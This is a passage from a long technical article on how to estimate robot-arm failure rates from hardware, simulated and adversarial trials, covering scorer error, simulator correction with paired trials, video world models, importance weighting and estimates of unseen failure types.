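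The correction also assumes that the scorer makes errors equally often for every policy and perturbation. A scorer who hopes the new policy will win may count its doubtful placements as successes, and a single value of *a* can't correct for that bias. Second scorers working from video should not be told which policy they are watching, though they may recognize it from its behavior. Arkhangelskiy acknowledges that, for this reason, the person who reviewed his 422 disputed episodes was not blind.

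When failures are rare, it is better to correct individual scores than to adjust the overall failure rate. In 299 trials with a 2% false-failure rate, the scorer would wrongly mark about six successes as failures. Reviewing the video of every apparent failure takes a few minutes and can remove nearly all of these errors. The Toyota team also used another easy check, comparing each recorded verdict with the one implied by the detailed answers, and corrected five rollouts as a result.

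Missed failures take much longer to find because they are hidden among the successes. If a second scorer watches 60 randomly chosen successes and finds no mistakes, as many as 5% of the successes could still be failures. A lab that wants to claim a strike rate below 1% from 299 clean trials must have someone rewatch all 299 or count strikes with a sensor.

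## Can simulation reduce the number of hardware trials?

A simulator records every contact exactly, so nobody has to rewatch 299 trials to look for a missed strike. A thousand simulated slides cost little more than electricity, and they never break a gripper. But the lab wants to know how often the real arm fails, and the simulated arm may fail more or less often. The lab can measure that difference with a small number of real trials and correct for it.

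### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply this idea to robot arms in a method called SureSim. The lab draws many scenes at random and simulates all of them. It then picks some of those scenes at random and runs them on the real robot as well. In terms of failures, the estimate is

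corrected failure rate = simulated rate over many scenes + (real rate − simulated rate) on the paired scenes

Suppose the simulated mug arm misses the rack in 9% of 1,000 slides. On another 50 slides, which the lab also runs on hardware, the simulated arm misses three times (6%) and the real arm six times (12%). Adding this gap of six percentage points to the 9% gives a corrected miss rate of 15%. This is higher than the 12% from hardware alone because those 50 slides were apparently easier than average, as the simulated arm missed 6% of them, compared with 9% of the others.

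The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because both simulated rates have the same expected value, so on average they cancel and leave the real rate. If the simulated arm never missed, for example, both would be zero and the estimate would be the ordinary 12%. SureSim puts a confidence interval around the estimate using a betting method like those described earlier, which is valid even for small samples.

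The cancellation works only if the paired scenes and the other scenes come from the same source. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition, because they had about 120 real objects and took the extra simulated ones from an existing library. In one experiment, the simulated score averaged 0.82 on models of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects, so the library was probably a little harder. The paired trials can't correct for that difference. In a mug test, testers can avoid the problem by writing one long list of mugs and slides, simulating all of it, and drawing the hardware trials from it at random.

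Other researchers have started to use the method. The MetaFine benchmark, from a different 2026 paper also titled *Beyond Binary Success*, combines the same estimator with simulated scenes that software reconstructs from images of real ones.

### How much the correction can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes across the paired scenes. Statisticians call the simulated outcome a control variate, meaning a second measurement that accounts for some of the chance variation in the first. Suppose the lab multiplies the simulated outcomes by a weight *b*. With unlimited simulation, the variance that remains per real trial is

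σ_R² − 2*b*ρσ_Rσ_S + *b*²σ_S²

where σ_R and σ_S are the standard deviations of the real and simulated outcomes. The best weight is *b* = ρσ_R/σ_S, which reduces the variance to σ_R²(1 − ρ²). The number of trials needed for a given precision falls by the same factor.

SureSim always uses a weight of 1. The table shows how many real trials, combined with simulation, would match 100 real trials alone, assuming that real and simulated outcomes have equal variance.

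| Correlation ρ | Real trials with the best weight | Real trials with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 20 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves at best a quarter of the trials, and a correlation of zero saves none. With a weight of 1, a poor simulator makes the estimate worse than one from hardware alone. Using the best weight is also a problem, because the lab has to estimate it from the same few trials. When Badithela and colleagues tested a standard control-variate method, its intervals seemed to miss the true value more often as more simulated trials were added.

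The SureSim evaluation used a Franka arm and two policies, with partial credit for steps such as a successful grasp. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and was tested on other objects. The correlation between simulated and real scores was about 0.7. With 60 paired results and 700 more simulated objects, the 90% interval shrank from 18.7 to 16 percentage points, which saved just over 25% of the hardware trials. Each of the 60 results was the average of five rollouts, so the experiment took 300 rollouts.

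The second policy, π0, put objects in a box. Each result came from a single rollout, the correlation was 0.59, and the saving was just over 20%. The correction reduced the variance by 48% for the first policy and 35% for the second, but the savings in trials were much smaller than the formula would suggest. This is partly because the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, and an interval that is valid for small samples has to allow for that.

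SureSim did not help when the team left out one of π0's four starting positions. That position was hard in both simulation and reality, and without it the correlation between the two fell from 0.59 to −0.05. The simulator had mostly predicted that one position was harder than the other three, which a lab could learn from a few real trials. In the remaining positions the policy scored 0.98 on average, so the real results hardly varied, and the correction roughly doubled their variance. A hedged version of SureSim limits the harm in such cases by reserving a quarter of the error budget for an ordinary interval from the real trials.

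The mug test would benefit less than these experiments, because it records only whether each slide causes a miss. In the earlier example, the miss rate averaged 12% and varied from mug to mug with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even a simulator that gave the exact miss rate for every mug would have a correlation of only 0.31 with the outcomes of single real slides, because each outcome would still be random. Such a simulator would save about 9% of the trials.

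Building the simulator also takes time. An accurate simulator for a camera-based policy in a new environment can take months of work, according to *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Cutting 300 mug trials by a quarter saves 10 staff-hours, so a simulator built only for this correction would have to be used in many tests before it saved more time than it took to build.

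### How well simulated scores match real ones

Many labs skip the correction and compare policies in simulation. Zhou and colleagues checked this approach while developing AutoEval by running six policies in SIMPLER, a simulator that closely copies real test scenes. They built a 3D model of their drawer with its exact dimensions and ran 50 simulated trials of each policy on each task.

| Task and policy | Real successes | Simulated successes |
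|---|---|---|
| Close drawer, OpenVLA | 46 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Close drawer, SuSIE | 13 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Eggplant to sink, Open π0 | 47 of 50 | 6 of 50 |
| Eggplant to basket, Open π0 | 7 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The simulator predicted real results well for opening a drawer but poorly for closing the same drawer. Across the six policies, the correlation between real and simulated successes was 0.94 for opening and 0.27 for closing. SuSIE, for example, ranked first at closing the simulated drawer but fourth at closing the real one. A lab that had checked its simulator only on opening would not have known that it was unreliable for closing.

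Peng and colleagues compared simulated and physical trials of three policies for the ManiGuard benchmark. In the Clutter task, the robot must retrieve an object from among other tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the Cabinet task, it must open a drawer under a similar rule. The team ran 30 rollouts of each policy in the original scene and another 30 after recolouring the target or moving the objects.

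| Scene | Rollouts that broke the safety rule, simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Cabinet, original | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Cabinet, changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

The simulator predicted task success well but not safety violations, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.09 across the 12 combinations of policy and scene. Even in the original Cabinet scene, where total violations were close (27 in simulation and 29 on the robot), the match is partly a coincidence because differences between policies offset each other. One policy broke the rule 12 times in simulation and 21 times on the robot, while the other two together broke it 15 times in simulation and 8 times on the robot.

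The physical scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones. A human operator judged the physical trials and software judged the simulated ones, so the standards may have differed. That could explain a gap of a few trials, but hardly one of 53. This result is discouraging for adversarial testers because the simulator was least informative about damage in a changed scene.

A high correlation across policies also doesn't mean that SureSim will save trials. The 0.91 correlation is based on averages over 30 rollouts, and averaging cancels most of the random variation. SureSim depends on the correlation across individual scenes for one policy, which is usually lower.

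### Contact, cloth and a hand in the scene

Sliding a simulated mug along a set path is easy, and LIBERO-MAX made changes during the task in thousands of simulated cases. Simulating what happens when the gripper touches the moving mug is harder. Zhou and colleagues list contact, collisions and friction among the things that simulators model poorly. Even a simulator with perfect physics would need accurate values for the friction of each surface and the delays in each motor. These values are hard to measure, and whether the mug slips or tips may depend on them.

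Cloth and liquids are even harder to simulate. Zhou and colleagues could not simulate their cloth-folding task because their simulator did not support soft objects at the time. ManiGuard does simulate liquids, so the tools are improving, but a lab would still have to check that spills happen about as often in simulation as they do in reality.

The tester's hand may be the hardest part to simulate. *RoboWM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, uses real scenes for its human-hand tasks because a hand in a physics engine would not reproduce how people handle objects. A simulated hand on a fixed path can show whether the arm would cross that path, but like the camera slider and the dummy hand, it can't react to the arm as a person would.

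Results can also differ greatly between simulators. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) reports that one fine-tuned policy succeeded in 97.65% of trials on a standard simulated benchmark and in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another simulator. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the scenarios were different too, and the study had no hardware trials to show which result was closer to reality.

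### Learned video models as test environments

A learned video model avoids much of the work of building a simulator. It takes the robot's next movements and a picture of the scene, and generates the frames the cameras would probably record. The policy uses those frames to choose its next movements, the model generates more frames, and the process repeats. Someone then scores the resulting video.

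In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared simulated robot trials with more than 1,600 real ones. The team fine-tuned the Veo 2 video model on robot recordings and used it to simulate eight versions of a policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

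Other video models make tasks too easy. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), policies did better in both video models tested than on the real robot, but the comparison used only five real rollouts per task and policy, so the real performance was very uncertain. *ProWorld* (2026) reports that generated video can turn a missed grasp into a successful lift, which is one cause of inflated scores. Adding failed attempts to the training data reduced the problem. Because video models can overestimate or underestimate success, a lab can't correct their success rates with a standard discount.

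ProWorld's simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.95 across three policies and four tasks. Some of that correlation may come from the tasks, since an easy task tends to be easy for every policy. *GeniWorld* (2026) also found a strong correlation on a two-armed robot in familiar scenes, and its model handled distracting objects better than the alternatives did. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but are useful for ranking policies. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that even the ranking can be wrong if a new policy reaches unfamiliar states or exploits an error in the video model.

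The Veo simulator also has no input for what an adversarial tester will do next, because it generates each video from the current images and the robot's planned poses. A lab could put a hand in the first image, but it would need another input to make the hand slide the mug when the gripper came within 15 centimetres. Episodes in the Veo tests also lasted only eight seconds, compared with a minute for a mug trial.

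### Choosing which hardware tests to run

Simulation may be more useful for finding weaknesses than for measuring failure rates. Suppose a lab has 200 possible slides, ten of which expose a real weakness, and its simulator flags eight of those ten along with 19 harmless slides. Testing the 27 flagged slides ten times each takes 270 hardware trials, or 36 staff-hours. Testing all 200 slides ten times each would take 267 staff-hours.

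Majumdar and colleagues built RoboART, which predicts a robot policy's weaknesses without simulating any movement. An image generator edits photographs of the starting scene, for example by adding a person or changing the lighting. The software then measures how far each edited image is from the training images in the policy's internal representation. It flags images beyond a certain distance, which the team sets so that the share of ordinary images flagged matches the policy's known failure rate. The predicted success rate under a new condition is the share of edited images that the software doesn't flag.

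The team checked RoboART's predictions for two policies under 12 altered conditions, using more than 500 hardware trials. The average difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. If the trials were spread evenly, each real rate came from about 20 trials, and chance alone would produce an average difference of nearly 0.1, so 0.10 is about as good a result as this test could show. Predictions with an average error of 0.19 are too inaccurate for estimating a failure rate, but they can still identify the worst conditions. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would lower success rates much more than having a person stand nearby. On hardware, a change of a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while the person made little difference.

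RoboART uses only images from the start of a trial, so it could find mugs and lighting that cause the policy to fail but not a badly timed slide.

*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that make a policy fail. The software bends a 3D model of an object by moving a few points on its surface, runs the policy on many variants in a simulator, keeps the variants with the lowest success rates, and changes those again. On 22 household objects, the search reduced simulated grasping success by an average of 76% relative to the original shapes.

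The team then 3D-printed four of the shapes and tested them on real arms. Two altered USB plugs cut the success rate for insertion from 90% to 22.5% and 55%, with 40 trials of each. The simulator had predicted 25% and 45%. An altered mustard bottle reduced grasping success from 80% to 30%, and an altered screwdriver reduced it from 90% to 35%, with 20 trials of each. One search tries hundreds of shapes, and testing 200 of them on hardware, with 40 trials each, would take more than 1,000 staff-hours at the pace of the mug test.

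A predicted failure still needs a physical trial, because a search for the lowest simulated score tends to find simulator errors as well as real weaknesses. If the simulated friction is too low for one curve, the search may select that curve even though a real gripper would hold it easily. Goel and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to other tasks and objects, since the simulator only approximates contact and friction. The Gemini Robotics team recreated some of its predicted safety failures with real props, including one in which the gripper touched a human hand.

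The lab should also test some slides that the simulator did not flag. In the example above, two of the ten weaknesses are among the 173 unflagged slides, so hardware trials of only the flagged slides would miss them. The failure rate on the flagged slides would also be far above the average for the whole list, so the lab would need to reweight the results to estimate that average.

### When the simulator is wrong

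The Clutter results show how misleading simulation can be without a correction. Ninety simulated rollouts without a violation would give a 95% upper bound of 3.3% on the violation rate if they were real trials. On the robot, 59% of the rollouts in the changed scene broke the safety rule. Simulating 9,000 rollouts without a violation would have lowered the bound to 0.03%, making the wrong estimate look more certain.

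With paired trials, the estimate would have been corrected for the 59-point gap. A corrected interval remains valid when the simulator is wrong. A bad simulator only makes the interval wider, much as a bad prior guess in AnyRank only increases the number of trials needed. But if the lab tunes the simulator to match the paired trials, it needs fresh paired trials to measure the gap, because the gap would look too small on the ones used for tuning.

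However, the correction helps little when no failures are observed. Suppose neither the real arm nor the simulated one hits the dummy hand in 50 paired slides. The real arm might still hit it in scenes where the simulated arm does not, and 50 trials only show that the rate of such strikes is below an upper bound of 5.8%. Even a million simulated slides without a strike can't bring the overall bound below that.

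## What do failures under an adversary say about ordinary use?

The 5.8% bound applies to slides. A café owner who buys the mug arm wants to know how often it will fail per mug, and most mugs reach the rack without anybody sliding them. To convert the bound into a per-mug failure rate, the lab also needs to know how often slides happen.

### From provoked failures to ordinary ones

The failure rate in use is a sum over everything that might disturb the robot:

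failure rate in use = Σ (how often a disturbance occurs) × (how often the robot fails when it occurs)

"No disturbance" is one of the terms, so the frequencies add up to 100%.

Suppose a tester pushes a robot arm in 20 trials and it fails in eight. The observed failure rate is 40%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. How much pushes contribute to the failure rate in ordinary use depends on how often they happen.

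| Pushes occur in | Contribution at 40% | Range from the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 use in 10 | 4 points | 1.9 to 6.4 points |
| 1 use in 100 | 0.4 points | 0.19 to 0.64 points |
| 1 use in 1,000 | 0.04 points | 0.019 to 0.064 points |

A physical adversarial test measures how often the robot fails when pushed, but not how often people will push it. The same eight failures could therefore be a serious problem in one building and hardly noticeable in another.

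For some failures, disturbances add little to the overall rate. Suppose the mug arm misses the rack in 12% of slides and 2% of undisturbed attempts, and somebody moves the mug in one use in 50. The overall miss rate is then 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 12%, or 2.2%, and almost nine tenths of the misses happen when nobody interferes. To estimate the overall rate as precisely as possible from 100 trials, a lab should run about 95 without a slide.

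An adversarial test is much more useful for failures that only a disturbance can cause, such as the arm hitting a hand that gets in its way. If 50 trials with the dummy hand produce no strikes, the upper bound on the strike rate when a hand is in the way is 5.8%. If a hand gets in the way in one use in 50, the upper bound across all uses is 2% of that, or about 0.12%. Reaching the same bound by watching ordinary use would take about 2,600 uses without a strike. This assumes that the one-in-50 figure is right and that the dummy is as easy to hit as a real hand.

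Measuring that frequency requires observing ordinary use. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for robots on critical missions that combines prior knowledge with observations of the working robot to estimate a range for how often regular and catastrophic events occur. A café could start by filming its robot and counting occurrences.

Even a long count can leave the frequency very uncertain. Suppose a camera records two pushes in 1,000 uses. The observed frequency is 0.2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.7%. Multiplying its limits by those of the failure rate gives a contribution of 0.005 to 0.46 percentage points, a hundredfold range. This range has at least 90% confidence, because two 95% intervals both contain the true values at least 90% of the time. Most of the uncertainty comes from the frequency, so watching several thousand more uses would narrow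 the range much more than pushing the arm another 20 times.

The lab can't observe every site where someone might install the arm, but it can publish a separate failure rate for each disturbance. Buyers can then weight each rate by how often that disturbance occurs at their own site. A single failure rate for a mixture of disturbances is much harder to adapt to a buyer's site.

### Weighting a sample of hard cases

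The failure rate for pushes also depends on the mix of strong and weak ones. Suppose ten of the 20 pushes in the test were strong and ten were weak, and the arm failed in seven of the strong ones and one of the weak ones, for a failure rate of 40%. If only 5% of pushes in ordinary use are strong, the failure rate per push there is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 10%, or 13%, about a third of the rate in the test.

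Importance weighting makes this correction trial by trial. Each trial gets the weight

*w* = (how often this case occurs in use) / (how often the test selects it)

and the estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials, divided by the number of trials. Strong pushes have a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and weak ones 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so the estimate is (7 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9)/20, which is again 13%.

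The estimate is right on average because the selection probability cancels. If a case occurs in ordinary use with probability *p*, and the test selects it with probability *q* and gives it the weight *p*/*q*, the case contributes *q* × *p*/*q* = *p* times its failure rate, as it does in use. The cancellation fails for a case that the test never selects. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the test distribution has to include every region where failures occur.

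The weights make some trials count much more than others. If the one weak push that failed had succeeded, the estimate would have been 3.5%, and a second weak failure would have raised it to 22.5%. The effective sample size, a common summary of the resulting loss of precision, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For these 20 pushes it is 11.

A well-chosen test can measure rare failures with few trials. Suppose one slide in 100 comes late, and the arm misses 40% of late slides but never misses the others. The overall miss rate is 0.4%, so 50 ordinary slides have only an 18% chance of including a miss. If the lab makes half of the 50 slides late, it should see about ten misses. Each miss gets a weight of 0.02, because late slides are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use. The estimate is then 0.4% on average, with a standard error of 0.11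 percentage points. Ordinary sampling would need about 3,100 slides to be as precise.

That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the lab doesn't know in advance that the arm never misses on the other slides. Each of those slides has a weight of 1.98, so a single miss among them would add four percentage points to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate. Even after 25 trials without a miss, the arm could still be missing on 11% of those slides. The standard error calculated from the results would not reflect this uncertainty.

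Some bounds do allow for failures that could have happened but didn't. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) derives one from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which adds an allowance for the observed spread and another for the largest possible weighted result. On the paper's benchmarks, this bound needed fewer samples than the exact binomial method. It would still be too loose to be useful for the 50 slides above, because in a standard version of the inequality the second allowance alone is about 35 percentage points.

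### Why an improvising tester can't supply the weights

To calculate a weight, the lab has to know both distributions. It can set the test distribution by drawing every slide from a random list, which also stops the tester from adapting. But nobody can write down the probabilities for a tester who improvises, for example by sliding the mug late because the gripper has just hesitated.

The lab could sort the improvised slides into late and early ones afterwards and weight each group by its frequency in use. This assumes that the tester's late slides are typical late slides, which is unlikely because a good tester picks the worst moment and angle within every group. The failure rate for each group will therefore probably be too high. Any kind of slide the tester never thought of gets no weight, however common it is in use.

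If the lab is unsure only about the frequencies in ordinary use, it can calculate the failure rate for several plausible values. In the example with strong and weak pushes, the failure rate per push is about 11% if 1% of pushes are strong, and 22% if 20% are. This range is wide but still more informative than the raw 40%.

### Learning where the failures are

Importance weighting saves the most trials when the test selects cases likely to fail, so the lab needs a way to predict which cases those are. Using a learned failure predictor for this goes back to *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), a study from the AI company DeepMind. The study tested a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing.

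A predictor needs examples of failure, but the final humanoid policy fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. It had trained for about 300,000 episodes, so collecting enough falls would have taken longer than the training. The team instead trained the predictor on earlier versions of the same policy, which fell more often. The predictor was a neural network that estimated the chance of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. Its estimated probabilities could be badly off for the final policy and still be useful, as long as they ranked the starting conditions well by risk.

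The simplest use is to find a failure. The software draws many ordinary starting conditions, runs the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the policy fails. Across five policies, this took a median of 5 episodes for the car instead of 1,000, and 33 for the humanoid instead of 110,000. The reported median speed-ups are 198 and 3,100 times.

To estimate the failure rate, the software draws an ordinary starting condition and keeps it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with four times the predicted risk is therefore twice as likely to be kept, and its result gets half the weight. The square root gives the most precise estimate when the outcome also depends on chance events that the tester can't control. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the predicted risk is above zero wherever failure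 is possible.

This saved far fewer episodes than the search did, because an estimate has to cover every weakness, while a search can stop after finding one. Estimating the true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the car (a 14-fold saving), and 15,000 instead of about 510,000 for the humanoid (a 34-fold saving).

Even the reduced numbers are large for hardware. At the pace of the mug test, 750 trials would take 100 staff-hours and 15,000 would take 2,000. The method also assumes that the lab can sample from the true distribution of starting conditions, and that weaker versions of a policy fail in ways related to how the final version fails. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because they also ran 5 million ordinary episodes of the car and 20 million of the humanoid. Nobody could run that many on a real arm, so a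 lab might not find an important failure that the predictor missed.

They suggest running ordinary and weighted tests side by side, and using the ordinary estimate if it includes at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of trials. They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, far fewer than random testing, but for one policy none of those conditions still caused a failure. A mug lab could do the same without machine learning by keeping a list of slides that made earlier versions fail.

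### Weighted tests on a real arm

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has since applied the approach to a physical robot, an arm that puts a banana on a plate. The team trained a small network on 99 labelled episodes to predict failure from the positions of the banana and plate in the first camera image. They then ran 50 weighted test trials and recorded the probability of selecting each scene.

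The original policy had an estimated failure rate of 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%). The final system, which switched to a specially trained policy in risky scenes, had an estimated rate of 3.7% (interval 1.3% to 6.6%). The 50 weights had an effective sample size of only 12.4.

Those intervals may be too narrow. The team calculated them by resampling the 50 trials, which can't account for the possibility that the robot might have failed in a heavily weighted scene where it happened to succeed. When He, Tian and colleagues collected training data, they chose most scenes by predicted risk and drew 10% uniformly at random. If the test used the same mixture, a failure in a scene rated as having almost no risk would have a weight of nearly 10. One such failure in 50 trials would add nearly 20 percentage points to the estimate.

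The paper also warns that its pool of candidate scenes may not match the conditions in which people would use the robot. The 11.2% failure rate applies to bananas placed as they are in that pool. To estimate the rate in kitchens from it, researchers would need data on where people leave bananas there.

*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article by DNV, which certifies industrial equipment, describes another way to choose tests. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates where safe behaviour turns into failure, and the software runs the next tests near that boundary. For the mug arm, this could locate the slide speed at which misses begin. RoboART's predictions from edited photographs could help in a similar way with lighting and table height. In both cases, the lab would still need to know how often each condition occurs in order to calculate a failure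 rate in use.

### How natural is the disturbance?

When nobody knows how often each disturbance occurs, the lab may still be able to judge which ones are plausible. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) does this for a robot arm that scratches a person's itch. The robot has to infer the itch's location from the person's movements, so an odd movement can make it fail. Almost any policy will fail if the simulated person may move in any way, which is the same problem as when a tester takes the mug away.

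Their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to be awkward but believable. The person maximizes

−(robot's reward) − *λ* × (distance from normal movement)

A second network, trained to tell the new movements from normal ones, measures the distance. When *λ* is zero, the person does whatever hurts the robot's performance most, and as *λ* becomes very large, the person behaves almost normally. RIGID repeats the training for many values of *λ* and plots each result by how natural the movement is and how badly the robot does. The outer edge of these points is the natural-adversarial frontier, which shows the worst performance found at each level of naturalness. A smaller area under the frontier means a more robust policy.

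Policies that succeeded almost every time with the normal simulated person had many failures at intermediate levels of naturalness. The team then checked the frontier against real people in virtual reality. Eight novices used the robot normally, and one of the researchers tried to make it fail. For both policies tested, all the participants' behaviour fell inside the frontier, so RIGID had found movements that were at least as natural and did more harm. The result suggests that a person improvising against a robot can miss failures that a systematic search finds, though the test included only one expert adversary.

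The comparison of training methods is more awkward for anyone who hopes that robustness carries over to ordinary use:

| Training method | Area under the frontier | Success with the normal simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 100% |
| Randomized human partners | 0.584 | 83% |
| PALM, which learns from varied human behaviour | 0.668 | 95% |
| Further training on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 100% |

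Randomizing the human partners made the policy more robust by this measure, but the policy then failed in 17% of ordinary interactions. PALM did slightly worse than ordinary training on both measures, although the paper's text says the existing methods improve robustness. The best method trained on failures that RIGID had found, so its low score may partly reflect training against the same kind of attack.

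Naturalness measures how easily a movement passes for the simulated person's, not how often it occurs. A score of 0.6 does not mean that the movement occurs in 60% of uses. The score can help a lab decide which failures to investigate first, but it can't replace the missing factor in the sum. He, Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that they judged naturalness against a simulated person, and that their network had no memory and so mostly detected unusual positions. It would be poor at recognizing a slide that is odd only in its timing.

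### Does surviving an adversary mean that a robot is safe?

When a determined tester can't make the arm fail, we can only conclude that ordinary users won't either if the tester's disturbances cover everything that happens in use and are at least as hard on the arm.

Tests probably can't cover every situation. *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is always possible to find another type of traffic scenario. The same is true of kitchens, where a tester may slide a mug in every direction but never think of leaving a teaspoon in it.

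Importance weights can bound the failure rate in use when the test only partly covers ordinary conditions. If no situation is more than *w* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *w* times the rate in the test. Suppose 95% of uses involve no disturbance, but only 10% of the test trials do. Then *w* is at least 9.5, and 50 trials without a failure leave an upper bound of at least 55% on the failure rate in use. If the test includes no undisturbed trials, this argument gives no bound.

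The lab may reply that an arm that copes with a sliding mug can also cope with a stationary one. This assumption about the policy is often reasonable, but a few undisturbed trials would test it. A disturbance that seems hard to a person may also be easy for a policy. A fast slide is obvious in the camera image, whereas a mug that creeps two centimetres across a wet table might not trigger any correction.

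A lab also cannot rely on adversarial results to choose the best policy for ordinary use. In the itch-scratching study, comparing only the areas under the frontier would have favored training with randomized partners over ordinary training, but the robot trained with randomized partners failed in one of every six normal user interactions.

Even if both conditions hold, 50 clean trials still allow a failure rate of 5.8% in the café.

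### Searching until the first failure

A tester who looks for a failure and stops at the first one gets only one number, the count of trials it took. If the first miss comes in trial 12, one in 12, or about 8%, seems a natural estimate of the miss rate.

That figure would be unreliable even if every slide had the same chance of causing a miss. The exact 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 28%. The estimate also tends to be too high, because an early miss inflates it greatly. For an arm with a true miss rate of 12%, dividing one by the number of trials gives 29% on average.

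When the tester chooses slides to cause a miss, the number of misses depends on the tester's skill as well as on the arm, and the resulting failure rate can be far higher than in ordinary use. In the DeepMind study, the guided search needed about 33 episodes to make the humanoid fall, which would suggest a failure rate of 3%. The humanoid's failure rate from ordinary starting conditions was about 0.0009%, more than 3,000 times lower.

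The count can still be a useful measure of effort. If the same tester needs ten minutes to defeat the old policy and two days to defeat the new one, the new one is probably harder to break. The lab would need several testers and would need to vary which policy each tester attacks first, because testers learn from the first policy they see.

### Failure types that nobody has seen yet

A lab that has found several kinds of failure will want to know whether there are others it hasn't seen. Suppose the mug arm fails in 12 of 40 trials. It places the mug to the left of the rack five times, drops it three times, and fails in four other ways once each: it catches the rack's edge, lets go too early, pushes the mug off the table, and freezes halfway.

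The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial shows a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trials. Here that is 4/40, or 10%. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, credits the idea to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good.

The estimate works by treating each of the 40 trials in turn as the last one and checking whether it showed a type of failure that the other 39 had not. Four trials did, which gives 10%. On average the estimate is slightly too high, by at most one divided by the number of trials. It is also imprecise because it rests on only four one-off types, and a second set of 40 trials could easily give 5% or 15%.

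*STADS* (2018) brought this method from ecology to software testing, treating program behaviours as species that a tester discovers. A robot lab's species are types of failure, which it has to define carefully. If the lab recorded the exact spot where each mug landed, nearly every failure would be unique and the estimate would approach 30%. If it classed every failure as "mug not on rack", the estimate would be zero. The types therefore belong in the written rules, alongside the definition of failure.

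One trial can also show several new types of failure. The arm might catch the rack, crack the mug and jam its gripper, adding three one-off types in a single trial. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, recommend counting the trials that contain at least one type seen in no other trial. If the four one-off failures had all occurred in two trials, the estimate would be 5% instead of 10%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's.

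If no trial fails, there are no one-off failures and the estimate is zero. The arm could still have weaknesses, since 40 clean trials leave an upper bound of 7.2% on the failure rate. Software testers avoid this problem by counting newly reached parts of the program instead of errors. A robot lab could similarly classify every trial, including the successful ones, by what the arm did. If 3 of 40 clean trials each showed a behaviour seen only once, such as regrasping the mug in mid-air, the chance of a new behaviour in the next trial would be about 7.5%. Any new kind of failure would also be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviours in general.

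All these estimates assume that sampling continues unchanged. A tester who learns from each trial breaks this assumption, as does a software-testing tool that uses earlier results to choose its next input. *STADS* reported good results for one such tool in a preliminary study. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators built for unchanging sampling substantially underestimate the remaining risk, because an adaptive search becomes more likely to find a given error over time. An engineer who relied on these estimators might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

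A human tester who gets better during testing could cause the same error. A tester who keeps repeating a slide that always works could cause a different one. Failure types seen only once then make up a smaller and smaller share of the trials, so the estimate falls towards zero even though the tester has stopped looking for other failures.

If the lab draws its slides from a fixed random list, the 10% is a fair estimate for the next slide on that list. The café's next mug comes from a different distribution, so a new type of failure could be much rarer there, or more common if the café regularly does something that isn't on the list.

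## What would it take to bound very rare failures?

How rare a failure has to be depends on how often the robot works. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day with a failure rate of 0.1% fails about once a day. At a rate of one in a million, it fails about once in 1,000 days, but a thousand such robots would together fail about once a day.

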